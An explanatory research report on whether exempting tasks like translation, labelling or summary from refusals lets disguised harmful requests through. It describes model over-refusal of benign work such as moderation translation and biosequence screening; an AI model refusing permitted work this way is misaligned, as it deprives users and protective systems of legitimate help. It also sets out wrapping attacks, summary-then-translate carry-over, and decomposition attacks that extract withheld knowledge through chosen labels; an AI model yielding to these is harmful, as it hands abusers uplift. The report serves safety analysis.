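# Does relaxing a language model's refusals by task let disguised harmful requests through?

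## What does it mean to relax refusals by task, and why would anyone do it?

A large language model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, usually with a sentence such as "I can't help with that". Relaxing refusals by task means making them less likely for some kinds of work, such as translation or classification, and leaving them as likely as before for everything else. The reason for doing this is that models that refuse dangerous requests often also refuse harmless work on texts that only sound dangerous.

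Developers train language models to refuse. A model that has only learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text will continue almost any prompt, including a request for help with a crime. In the safety training that follows, developers first show the model example prompts paired with the replies they want, which for dangerous prompts are refusals. Then people or other models compare several replies to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Some companies also add a classifier, a separate program that scores the traffic and blocks whatever looks dangerous, whether or not the model would have answered.

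The examples teach the model to associate certain kinds of prompt with refusal, but they don't define harm, so the model also refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, the word "kill" appears both in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and in a question about how to kill a person. Researchers therefore distinguish *harmful-refusal*, the correct refusal of a harmful request, from *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request that the model should have carried out.

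Researchers mostly measure over-refusal with two collections of test prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) extends the idea to 80,000 machine-generated prompts. Maskey, Yadav et al. (2026) point out in *SafeConstellations* that benchmarks of this kind mostly test general queries and overlook structured prompts. Much commercial use consists of structured prompts, which apply a fixed instruction to a new piece of text each time.

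### One sentence under five instructions

A structured prompt has two parts. The *task frame* is the instruction, such as "translate this" or "label the sentiment of this". The *carried text* is the text the user supplies for the model to work on. For example, the carried text might be a line from an angry letter to a town council: "If you close the clinic, I will burn the town hall down."

If a user asks the model to pick a sentiment label for the letter from a fixed list, it should answer "negative", which doesn't help anyone commit arson. If the user asks for keywords, it might return "clinic, closure, threat, arson", which gives an arsonist no more help than the letter itself.

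Translating the threat into French is a less comfortable case. The model adds no ideas, but it produces a complete threat in a language in which that threat did not exist before. A clerk who cannot read the original letter needs that translation, and so does someone who wants to frighten a French-speaking council.

Whether rewriting a threatening line is harmful depends on the instruction. Making it calmer is helpful, but a request to "make this more frightening" gives the user a better threat than they started with. Continuation is riskier because the model has to invent what comes next, which could be a plan. A sensible assistant would label the line without hesitation and translate it, perhaps with a note, but would need more context before making it more frightening or continuing it.

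The carried text is the same in all five cases, but the *uplift*, meaning what the output adds to the harm a user could already do without it, varies. Researchers capture part of this difference by sorting tasks according to their output. A *closed-ended task* has a bounded output, such as one label from a fixed list, while an *open-ended task* produces new text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, use this division to decide which refusals count as mistakes. They regard refusal as defensible when the task is to continue a passage, draft a message or reply in a conversation, since the new text may restate the harmful material. They class translation as closed-ended, although a translation also restates its text, and not everyone agrees that refusing to translate is an error. They leave rewriting off the benign list because a request to rephrase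 can itself be a harmful instruction.

A refusal is *task-conditioned* when its likelihood depends on the frame while the carried text stays the same. Some of this dependence is clearly desirable. A *task exemption* deliberately lowers refusal for a listed set of tasks and aims to improve on the dependence the model already has. For example, SafeConstellations adjusts the model's internal activations when it detects a task that the application's developer has listed as benign.

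The objection is that someone whose harmful question is refused can resubmit the same material as the text for an ordinary task to process, which makes it a *wrapped request*. If the model then gives help under the exempted task that it refuses when asked directly, the exemption has become a *laundering channel*. A task that returns a one-word sentiment label leaves little room for this, but one that returns paragraphs leaves more.

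### What refusals cost in ordinary work

Over-refusals are harder to work around when a company runs one instruction over ten thousand customer reviews, because nobody is reading each reply and rephrasing the request as a person in a chat window could. In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey and colleagues describe a support system that might refuse to score a review containing the phrase "killer good", and a translation service that might reject historical documents about wars or revolutions. Such systems use the same instruction every time, so whatever triggers a refusal will trigger it again.

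The most detailed figures by task come from Maskey, Dras and Naseem. They created 3,725 prompts by placing twelve task frames around texts that ranged from everyday instructions to openly harmful requests. They gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download in 2024. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer something else instead of doing the task. The table shows the results for the eleven frames with a reported over-refusal rate.

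| Task frame | Output | Benign cases | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | closed-ended | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment label | closed-ended | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Keywords | closed-ended | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Conversational reply | open-ended | 186 | 17 | 9.1% |
| Message drafting | open-ended | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Continuation | open-ended | 186 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | closed-ended | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
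| Shuffling characters | closed-ended | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling words | closed-ended | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Decryption | closed-ended | 60 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Answering from a supplied document | closed-ended | 30 | 0 | 0.0% |

Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, returns the whole carried text with labels attached, while sentiment classification returns a single word. Llama refused tagging in 1.6% of benign cases and sentiment classification in 27.7%, so the amount of text the output would repeat doesn't explain these refusals. Uplift doesn't explain them either, because a sentiment label would, on any reasonable estimate, be of little use to a criminal.

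At the top of the table, the order of translation, sentiment and keywords could easily be different in another sample. Translation had 18 refusals in 49 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 51%. Sentiment had 13 in 47, which gives an interval of about 17% to 42%. The gap between keywords and part-of-speech tagging, however, is far too wide to be sampling noise.

The pattern could still be partly due to the texts, because the unequal counts mean that the frames did not all carry the same set. The six frames with 186 benign cases each probably make the fairest comparison. Among those, Llama refused 5.9% to 9.1% of cases on the three open-ended tasks and 0.5% to 1.6% on the three closed-ended ones, which fits a concern for uplift. Its refusals are therefore roughly sensible on these six tasks and poor on three others that businesses use constantly.

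Models differ in how often they over-refuse and on which tasks. SafeConstellations tested four model families on 1,047 prompts covering five tasks. Llama over-refused most. Anthropic's Claude was consistently cautious but rarely over-refused. OpenAI's GPT-4o over-refused mildly, mainly when asked to translate into Hindi, Urdu or Nepali. On the 270 prompts held back for testing, Llama-3.1-8B over-refused 48 and Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, over-refused 22. But Qwen refused 63% of the decryption tasks, which Llama hardly ever refused, so a list of exemptions drawn up for one model would miss the problem in the other.

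The clearest case of refusals damaging a protective use comes from content moderation. *Translate, then Detect (2025)*, by researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of the Basque Country, tested whether abusive posts in languages that lack good detection software could be found by translating them into English and running an English toxicity classifier on the result. The tests covered 17 languages. When Llama-3.1-8B did the translating, it refused to translate some of the toxic posts, which are the ones the system exists to catch. A classifier that receives a polite English refusal instead of a translation has nothing toxic to flag.

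The researchers then trained the same model further on translation examples. Refusals fell in all 17 languages. By a standard measure, the model also got better at separating toxic from harmless posts in 11 of them, mostly languages with plenty of text online. Human annotators checked a sample of the posts that the software had flagged as refused and found that the retrained model had translated every one.

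Annotators confirmed all the flagged refusals they checked in Thai and German but only 40% in Levantine Arabic, so the automatic count overstates refusals there. The extra training also changed the quality of the translations, so the improvement in detection does not show how much refusals alone had reduced it. Still, the retraining worked as an exemption for translation built into the model. The study did not measure whether the retrained model had also become more willing to help with harmful requests outside translation.

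### Whether current models still do this

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only small models. The leading models of 2026 get very different results on their developers' own tests. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on safety and capability, with each major release. One of the tests it reports measures how often a model refuses benign requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives these refusal rates:

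| Model | Direct access, no standing instructions | Consumer site, with Anthropic's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also describes over-refusal of benign requests as rare. Security-related coding is a partial exception. Anthropic found that in this area Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused benign ones more often.

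Rates below 2% are far lower than Llama's 24% to 37%, but they don't show that the problem has gone, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards that surround the public product and reports the results by model, not by task frame. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic over-refusal test sets close to saturated for current models, meaning that too few refusals remain to tell one model from another. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, though, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would meet there came from the classifier.

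The difference is clearest in biology. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 produced six scorable answers on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Every refusal was a block that returned no text. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of the same cases. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at twelve benign biology prompts, each tried five times. Twelve prompts are too few to support a general rate, but they show that an average across 16 policy areas can hide a subject in which a model usually refuses. In the same benchmark, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% under the standard prompt framing to 86.7% under an alternative one.

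These blocks also affect closed-ended protective work. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models 200 biological sequences to screen for danger, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of them (57 toxin stand-ins and 37 benign sequences), and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 (71 and 18). The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. As with moderation in older models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused most often on the items that the screener most needed to see. Maskey and colleagues had a similar problem on a small scale when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to check GPT-4o's sorting of replies into answers and refusals, and safety measures stopped some of those judgments.

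Anthropic has since relaxed some of these safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. That exemption depends on a request's subject rather than its task. Refusals on ordinary benchmarks also continued. In October, *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate an environment in text, recorded refusals on 41.4% of items for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40.9% for Fable 5.1. Sixteen of the twenty models tested had no such refusals. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since the benchmark did not set out to separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

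So there is still a case for relaxing refusals even with better models, although much of what would be relaxed is now in the software around the model. These figures don't show who would benefit. The clerk who needs the letter to the council translated and the person who wants to send it in French can type the same prompt. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic also considers who the customer is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos.

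A task exemption on its own contains no such check. It applies whenever the instruction is present, and anyone can copy an instruction. A company that writes the instruction itself and lets strangers supply only the text to be processed has some control over the output. A chat service has much less, because the user writes both. Can a system tell the people an exemption is meant to serve from those who would abuse it? Where it can't, does the exempted task give abusers anything useful?

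## Is it an error to refuse to translate or label a harmful text?

Whether an exempted task gives abusers anything useful depends partly on what counts as a harmful output, and researchers disagree about that. Suppose a user pastes in a page of extremist propaganda and asks for a translation, and the model refuses. The refusal is a mistake by the definition in *SafeConstellations* (Maskey et al.), but *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu et al., 2026) would count it as correct and the translation as the failure.

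### Two ways to score the same translation

SafeConstellations defines over-refusal by two conditions. With *x* for the carried text and *t* for the task, a reply is an over-refusal if

the model refuses the prompt made of *x* and *t*, and Intent(*t*) = benign.

The researchers list translation and sentiment analysis as benign tasks, and their condition about intent doesn't mention the text to be translated or labeled. They therefore count refusing either task as an error, however vile the text. They reason that the model has reacted to the words in the text and overlooked what the user asked it to do. A reply that does the task and adds a warning still counts as a good one.

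Maskey and colleagues generally judge refusals by the task, but they make an exception for jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to talk a model out of its safety training. They write that a model should refuse these whatever the task. But 82 of the jailbreak prompts in their test set are inside sentiment or translation tasks, where refusals count as errors under both the formula and the researchers' own table of the data.

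Chu and colleagues use "in-content harm risk" to mean a model's tendency to continue a harmless-looking task after meeting harmful material in the user's input, and to produce harmful output as a result. They think a model should stop work at once and report the material, as they would expect a conscientious person to do.

Their main evidence for this standard is the conduct of professional translators. They say the ethics code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as text about producing weapons, even though translation is morally neutral in itself. They also cite Tarek Mehanna, an American convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda, whose activities included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website.

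The comparison is weaker than it looks. Whether a translation harms the public interest depends on who wants it. Court interpreters translate threats and intelligence linguists translate bomb manuals, and both are accepted as legitimate work. Human translators usually know their client, while a model is often given only the text and a one-line instruction. The Mehanna case doesn't settle much either. American law on material support covers work done in coordination with a banned group, but not independent advocacy. Mehanna had also travelled to Yemen to seek terrorist training, and the appeals court found the evidence about that trip sufficient to uphold the terrorism convictions.

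The way Chu and colleagues measure failure is also a problem. They send each output to OpenAI's moderation model, a classifier that flags text in categories such as violence and hate, and have people check a sample. But they used the same kind of classifier to choose their source texts. A faithful translation of a flagged passage will usually be flagged too, so a model that does the task well will usually fail. The score shows whether a model produced harmful text, but not whether the user gained anything from it.

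Comparing the texts resolves some of the disagreement. Many of the harmful texts in SafeConstellations are questions or commands, such as a question about how to blow up a house. The set also includes harmful answers, but the printed example is a single opening sentence that introduces instructions without giving any. Maskey and colleagues use a similar example in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, where the text to be translated into French is a question about making a toxic gas at home. Translating such a question produces the same question in French, without a method for making the gas.

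Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model answer harmful questions in ten categories, then used the 1,357 answers that the classifier flagged. These answers average about 311 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or a little over 200 words. Someone could consistently hold that a model should translate the question about the house but refuse to translate working instructions for blowing it up.

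The two groups' results don't conflict on labelling, because none of the nine tasks that Chu and colleagues tested involves it. Their principle would seem to forbid labelling harmful text too, but that would be wrong, because a content moderation system can't do its job if it stops whenever it encounters harmful content.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October 2025 version, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It forbids them to produce "restricted" content, which covers dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data, and limits "sensitive" content such as erotica and gore. However, models should carry out limited requests to transform or analyse such content when the user has supplied it directly. The listed tasks are translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar.

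This is a task exemption in writing, with conditions attached:

- The output may contain only material drawn from the user's own input.
- The model may not invent or infer missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity.
- The user must paste in the content. A title or a web address doesn't count, because the model would then be fetching the material itself.
- The exception covers information only, so a model may not carry out a forbidden action on the grounds that it is "translating" a plan.

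OpenAI gives two reasons for the exception. The first is that someone who already has a text gains little from having it transformed, especially since ordinary software can translate, format or check spelling. The second is that such transformations have many legitimate uses, including moderation and data labelling.

The first reason works best when the user and the eventual reader are the same person. A propagandist who translates a recruitment pamphlet already has it, but the translation gives new readers access. The uplift is still limited because other translation tools exist, though this is less reassuring for languages that those tools handle badly. Other tools also reduce the harm a refusal does to an honest user who can go elsewhere, but they help much less when a company has built a model into its moderation system.

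OpenAI's examples are mild. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. In the other, a user wants names, class years and phone numbers extracted from an alumni directory. Taken literally, the exception also covers pasted weapon instructions, since OpenAI classifies those as restricted content. But the same document begins with a commitment that the models should never be used to facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI doesn't specify which principle takes precedence when someone asks for a translation of a weapons manual.

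A separate rule on illicit behaviour still applies to transformations. Under it, a model should refuse to help a user who reveals a criminal purpose, even with something it would give to anyone else. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb gets the answer, but a user who says they need it to buy enough explosives gets a refusal. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime, not that it would provide uplift, since the formula is in any school textbook. The model is also told never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to comply. So it should refuse to translate a threat for a user who says it is meant to frighten the town council, but it would probably translate the same threat for a user who pastes it without comment.

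Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec already allowed transformations of restricted content but barred them for sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplied the text. OpenAI judged that category bad enough to bar transformations despite their low added risk.

OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, introduced a version dated 29 October 2026 that reorganises the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the exception probably survives in much the same form.

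Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, and how much difference its help would make, which is less when the information is freely available. Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across that group. It should decline some tasks that are so dangerous that even one sender in a million misusing them would be too many.

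This reasoning and OpenAI's exception would probably both lead a model to translate the letter to the town council. They could lead to different decisions about a detailed protocol for a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's approach allows a model to refuse because the possible disaster is so large, even if most people who paste in such a protocol are researchers and the translation would add little to what they already have.

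### Material the user has and material the user wants

OpenAI's exception depends on the difference between asking a model to change the form of harmful material the user already has and asking it to supply harmful material the user partly or wholly lacks. Only the second kind of request gives the user harmful knowledge that was not in the prompt.

The easiest case is a harmful question placed inside another task. If a model is asked to translate "How do I blow up a house?" into Spanish, the right output is the same question in Spanish. A model that replies with a method has answered the question instead of translating it, and no reasonable exemption for translation would cover that reply. Translating the question would avoid both over-refusing and giving harmful instructions.

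Harder cases arise when the task seems to require additions. For example, a user might ask for a translation of instructions that are missing a quantity. A careful translator would leave the gap, but a language model trained on many similar documents might fill it because the sentence reads more naturally that way. Chu and colleagues similarly worry that a model might translate harmful material and then elaborate on it from what it learned in training. To address this, one of their measures, a groundedness score, estimates how closely an output is based on the supplied text. Such a score is closer to what OpenAI's exception requires than a classifier that only looks for harmful words.

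Requests to correct a text are also hard to judge. OpenAI allows a model to improve grammar but not to clarify or correct harmful instructions. But a misplaced comma in a recipe can leave it unclear which ingredient goes in first. To fix the grammar, the model then has to choose the order, and if it chooses correctly, it gives the user knowledge they lacked.

Users may also say "translate" when they are asking for more than translation. Turning a plain description of a computer attack into working code is extension, even though it resembles translation from English into a programming language, because the model has to supply hundreds of details that the description leaves out.

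OpenAI's rule against supplying new restricted or sensitive material has no exception for good causes. It applies even to a moderator who wants fresh examples of hateful posts to test a filter. That is a real drawback, but applying the rule doesn't require believing the user's story.

### What each task can add

Neither group of researchers measured uplift, but it is possible to reason about what each kind of output could contribute.

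| Task | What the output can add | When an abuser gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A verdict on the text | The user has chosen labels that test whether a plan would work |
| Summary | The main points without the padding | The source is long and technical |
| Translation | A version in another language | The user can't read the original, or wants to reach new readers |
| Decoding | A readable version of a coded text | Somebody else encoded it |
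| Rewrite | Clearer or more persuasive wording | The wording itself does the damage, as in a scam or a threat |
| Extension | New content | Nearly always |

How much harm each task adds depends on the kind of harmful text. Instructions are dangerous because of the facts they contain, so improving the prose adds little, but adding a step may add a lot. Threats and propaganda are dangerous because of their wording and who reads them, so rewriting them can add more harm than writing a new paragraph, and translating them spreads them to new readers.

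How much the output tells the user varies most with decoding. A user who wrote and encoded a message learns nothing when a model decodes it, but one who intercepted the message learns everything it says. The prompt might look identical in both cases.

Summaries are riskier than their length suggests. For somebody without training, the hard part of using a 200-page technical report may be finding the two pages that matter, and a summary can help with that even though it adds no facts. OpenAI's point about ordinary software is weaker here, since spell-checkers and older translation programs can't pick out the important pages.

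Even people who favour exemptions disagree about rewriting. OpenAI lists paraphrasing among the permitted transformations, while SafeConstellations marks rephrasing as a task with harmful intent, even for 41 prompts whose texts are harmless everyday instructions. The later work by Maskey and colleagues suggests a better place to draw the line. Their example of a rewrite that a model should refuse asks for a more *persuasive* version of a call to bomb civilian infrastructure. That request would strengthen the quality that makes the text dangerous, unlike a request to rewrite it in plain English for a police report.

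### How much can a label give away?

The number of available labels limits how much information a label can reveal. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A label chosen from *k* options can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. With three labels (positive, negative and neutral), the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

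The information from repeated answers adds up, but twenty labels with three options each carry at most 32 bits in total, because they can form 3²⁰ different sequences, about 3.5 billion, and log₂ of that number is 31.7. This limit holds even if the user chooses each new text after seeing the previous label. The real figure is usually much lower, because the maximum requires all three labels to be equally likely each time. Anyone who has read the letter to the town council, for example, already expects the label "negative" and learns almost nothing from seeing it.

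Claude Shannon estimated in the early 1950s that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so thirty-two bits is about half a line of text. One of the passages Chu and colleagues used is 311 tokens long and would hold something like a thousand bits, far too many to recover from twenty sentiment labels.

The limit applies only if the user sees nothing but the label. Models often add an explanation, which can be any length. An application can enforce the limit by discarding everything except the label, but a chat window generally shows the whole response.

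Even then, limiting how much information a label can carry doesn't rule out harm. A stalker who has narrowed a search to two addresses needs only one more bit, and someone with a nearly complete plan might need only a "yes" about one doubtful step. The choice of labels therefore matters. Labeling a text "positive, negative or neutral" doesn't reveal whether a poisoning method works, but a would-be poisoner could use "correct or incorrect" to check it. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining possibilities are enough to pick out one from about a million. A company can prevent such checks by fixing the list of labels in advance, but a user who writes the list can design it for that purpose.

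*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general version of this problem. An attacker splits a harmful question into smaller questions that each look acceptable, then works out the forbidden conclusion from the answers, so the model never has to state it. A safety test that examines one reply at a time would pass every reply. The researchers instead measure leakage by how much the answers together help the attacker infer what the model was supposed to withhold. They also prove that a defence which caps this leakage must give up some usefulness, because the same answers help innocent users.

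The proof is about information and doesn't depend on the particular models of 2024. For a task exemption, it means that a limit on each output limits the total only if the number of outputs is also limited. It also gives another reason to care about where the content comes from, because the attacker Glukhov and colleagues describe is trying to extract what the model knows. A translation of the attacker's own text reveals very little of that, however long it is, but a one-word verdict on whether a step is correct reveals some of it.

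### Where translation belongs

Translation fits badly among the closed-ended tasks, where Maskey and colleagues put it alongside sentiment labeling. A sentiment label is one word however long the text is, but a translation grows with its source, and the user decides how long the source is. Translation therefore isn't closed-ended if the term means that the output has a fixed maximum size.

Translation is also bounded in that the source text largely determines what a faithful translation may contain, so the model has little freedom to add anything. Someone who reads both languages well learns almost nothing from the output, but someone who can't read the original may learn everything in it. Nothing in the task frame identifies the reader.

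The carried text also limits the output of decryption, part-of-speech tagging and word shuffling. It would be clearer to sort tasks by what limits the output, which can be a fixed list (labels), the carried text (translation, decoding and, roughly, summary) or very little (extension and continuation). Chu and colleagues similarly group their nine tasks by how much they depend on knowledge the user supplied. Translation, polishing and summary depend on it most. Extension, explanation and story writing combine it with what the model already knows, and writing new posts on the same topic relies mainly on the model's own knowledge.

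OpenAI's exception divides tasks in nearly the same way as Chu and colleagues do. OpenAI treats tasks that stay close to the user's text as the safest to permit because they add the least, whereas Chu and colleagues consider them especially vulnerable because they reproduce harmful text most often. Both can be true, but OpenAI's description is more relevant if the concern is what an abuser can do that they couldn't do before.

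Refusing to apply an ordinary label to a harmful text is almost always an error. Refusing to translate is an error for harmful questions, abusive posts on their way to a moderator, and most threats. A clerk who receives a threat plainly needs to understand it, and someone who wants to send one could use another tool. Refusing is defensible for a much smaller group of texts, such as detailed instructions for weapons capable of mass casualties, where the harm from even a few more people being able to follow them could outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else. A list of exempted tasks can't separate these texts from the rest, because the instruction is "translate this" in every case.

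## Do models comply more when harmful text arrives inside a task?

Some models will summarise a harmful document that they refuse to translate and would refuse to write. Researchers measured this in 2024 on models that are now obsolete. In a larger 2026 test, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, newer models often carried out ordinary tasks on harmful text, although most of their output repeated what the user had pasted in.

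### Summaries and translations in 2024

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, collected documents that a safety-trained model would normally refuse to write. They started with 520 harmful questions that models refuse when asked directly, and used automated attacks to make Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, two small models from 2023, answer them. They removed answers that were not in English or were mostly repetition, which left 6,985 documents.

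They then gave each document to two chat versions of Llama 2, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 13 billion. Each document appeared under seven task frames and once with no instruction. The researchers counted a task as carried out if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I apologize". The last two columns of the table show how often the models carried out each task when the researchers first asked for a summary of the same document.

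| Task frame | 7B | 13B | 7B, after a summary | 13B, after a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sentence summary | 26.0% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| Sentiment | 18.9% | 19.7% | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Restoring capital letters | 16.1% | 22.0% | 27.9% | 26.0% |
| Answering a question about the document | 12.8% | 11.3% | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| Topic label | 12.7% | 16.6% | 26.7% | 22.4% |
| No instruction | 11.6% | 11.2% | 13.3% | 18.4% |
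| Writing the next sentence | 8.7% | 15.7% | 12.9% | 15.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 7.7% | 10.5% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

Compared with giving no instruction, asking the smaller model for a summary more than doubled the share of replies without a refusal, while asking for a translation cut it by about a third. So putting harmful text inside a task doesn't always make a model more compliant. Even when asked for a summary, both versions of Llama 2 refused more than 70% of the documents.

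Llama 2 also complied less often when the document was more toxic. The smaller model summarised 17.4% and translated 2.3% of the thousand documents that a toxicity scorer rated worst, compared with 39.0% and 19.0% of the thousand rated mildest. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) found a similar tendency in nine models asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused the more toxic inputs disproportionately often, even though a refusal leaves the user with the more hateful version.

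Searching for stock phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, but its errors here probably make the gap between summary and translation look smaller than it was. The phrases are all in English, so a refusal written in Chinese would count as a completed translation. The list also includes fragments such as "As an", which could appear in a completed summary and make it count as a refusal.

The order of the tasks mattered too. The smaller model translated 29.2% of documents after being asked to summarise them, whether or not it did so, compared with 7.7% without that earlier request. For the thousand worst documents, the rate rose from 2.3% to 21.0%. The paper reports this as an 813% increase, but that is a rise from 23 documents to 210. Asking for a translation first had almost no effect on later translations, so showing the document twice does not by itself explain the rise.

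Fu and colleagues found a similar rise when the earlier document was harmless. This suggests that the model was continuing a pattern of compliance and no longer checking each new text, though the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The effect was much weaker in the larger model, whose translation rate rose by only about five percentage points. The two models clearly differed on translation, although the researchers call their results essentially identical.

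A company that runs one instruction over separate documents can easily avoid this carry-over by starting a new conversation for each document. A chat service can't do that, because its users decide what to ask next. An exemption for summaries could therefore weaken refusals on tasks the service didn't mean to exempt, at least in a model that behaves like the smaller Llama 2.

In a follow-up, *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models on examples of handling harmful documents safely. Strengthening safety on the tasks most open to misuse helped protect the models but made them somewhat less useful. This is roughly the reverse of exempting a task from refusals, and supports the idea that refusal on one task affects refusal on others.

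### Nine tasks and nine models in 2026

Chu and colleagues tested a broader range of models. They started with 2,500 machine-written answers, five to each of 500 questions, and screened them with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which left 1,357 harmful passages. Human annotators checked 400 of these and agreed that all were harmful.

The researchers combined every passage with each of nine tasks, which produced 12,213 responses from each model and about 110,000 in all. The same classifier labeled the responses, and it agreed with two human annotators on about 81% of a sample of 600. The *harmful response rate* for a task is the share of the 1,357 passages that led to a harmful response.

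The next table shows that rate averaged over the nine models. It also shows the groundedness score, which runs from 1 for a response unconnected to the supplied passage to 5 for one based wholly on it. The researchers calculated this score only for responses the classifier flagged.

| Task | Harmful response rate | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Chinese | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Detailed summary | 40.0% | 4.96 |
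| Explanation with examples | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Story based on the passage | 32.5% | 4.75 |
| Polishing | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Extension | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Advice on spreading the content | 14.5% | 4.65 |
| New posts in the same style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| New posts on the same topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

Three of the nine tasks are hard to call harmless. The last two involve writing posts about an invented ethnic group that follow the passage's style or topic, which means writing new hate speech when the passage is hateful. Another involves giving advice on spreading harmful material. On average, the models produced harmful responses least often on these three tasks, so some of the difference between tasks seems to be an appropriate response to harmful instructions.

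The averages also depend on which nine models the researchers chose, because the models differ a great deal. The last two columns of the table below show the rates across all nine tasks for two kinds of passage.

| Model | All passages | Graphic violence | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% | 66.4% | 36.9% |
| Vicuna | 43.2% | 59.0% | 54.3% |
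| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% | 79.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% | 71.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemma | 11.8% | 45.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% | 36.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3's overall figure is probably too high. The study also reports that Llama 3 gave an average of 0.178 harmful responses per passage across the nine tasks, or 2.0%, and the breakdown by category supports this lower figure. Llama 3 has the lowest rate of the models tested whichever figure is used.

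Every model produced harmful responses more often for graphic violence than for self-harm instructions. Graphic violence is less dangerous because a gory description gives a reader very little they could use, and similar descriptions appear in crime novels and court reports. Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate of 38.9% therefore overstates its rate on the more dangerous self-harm instructions, which was 6.8%. GPT-5.2's rate of nearly a third on self-harm instructions is more worrying.

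Chu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as less safe than GPT-4 Turbo in this test because its rate was 35.5%, compared with the older model's 21.7%. OpenAI may have wanted some of this change. When GPT-5.2 came out, the Model Spec had an exception for transforming user-supplied text, and a model that followed it would score badly on this measure. The exception can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't cover extending such text, and GPT-5.2 produced harmful extensions for 35.4% of the passages.

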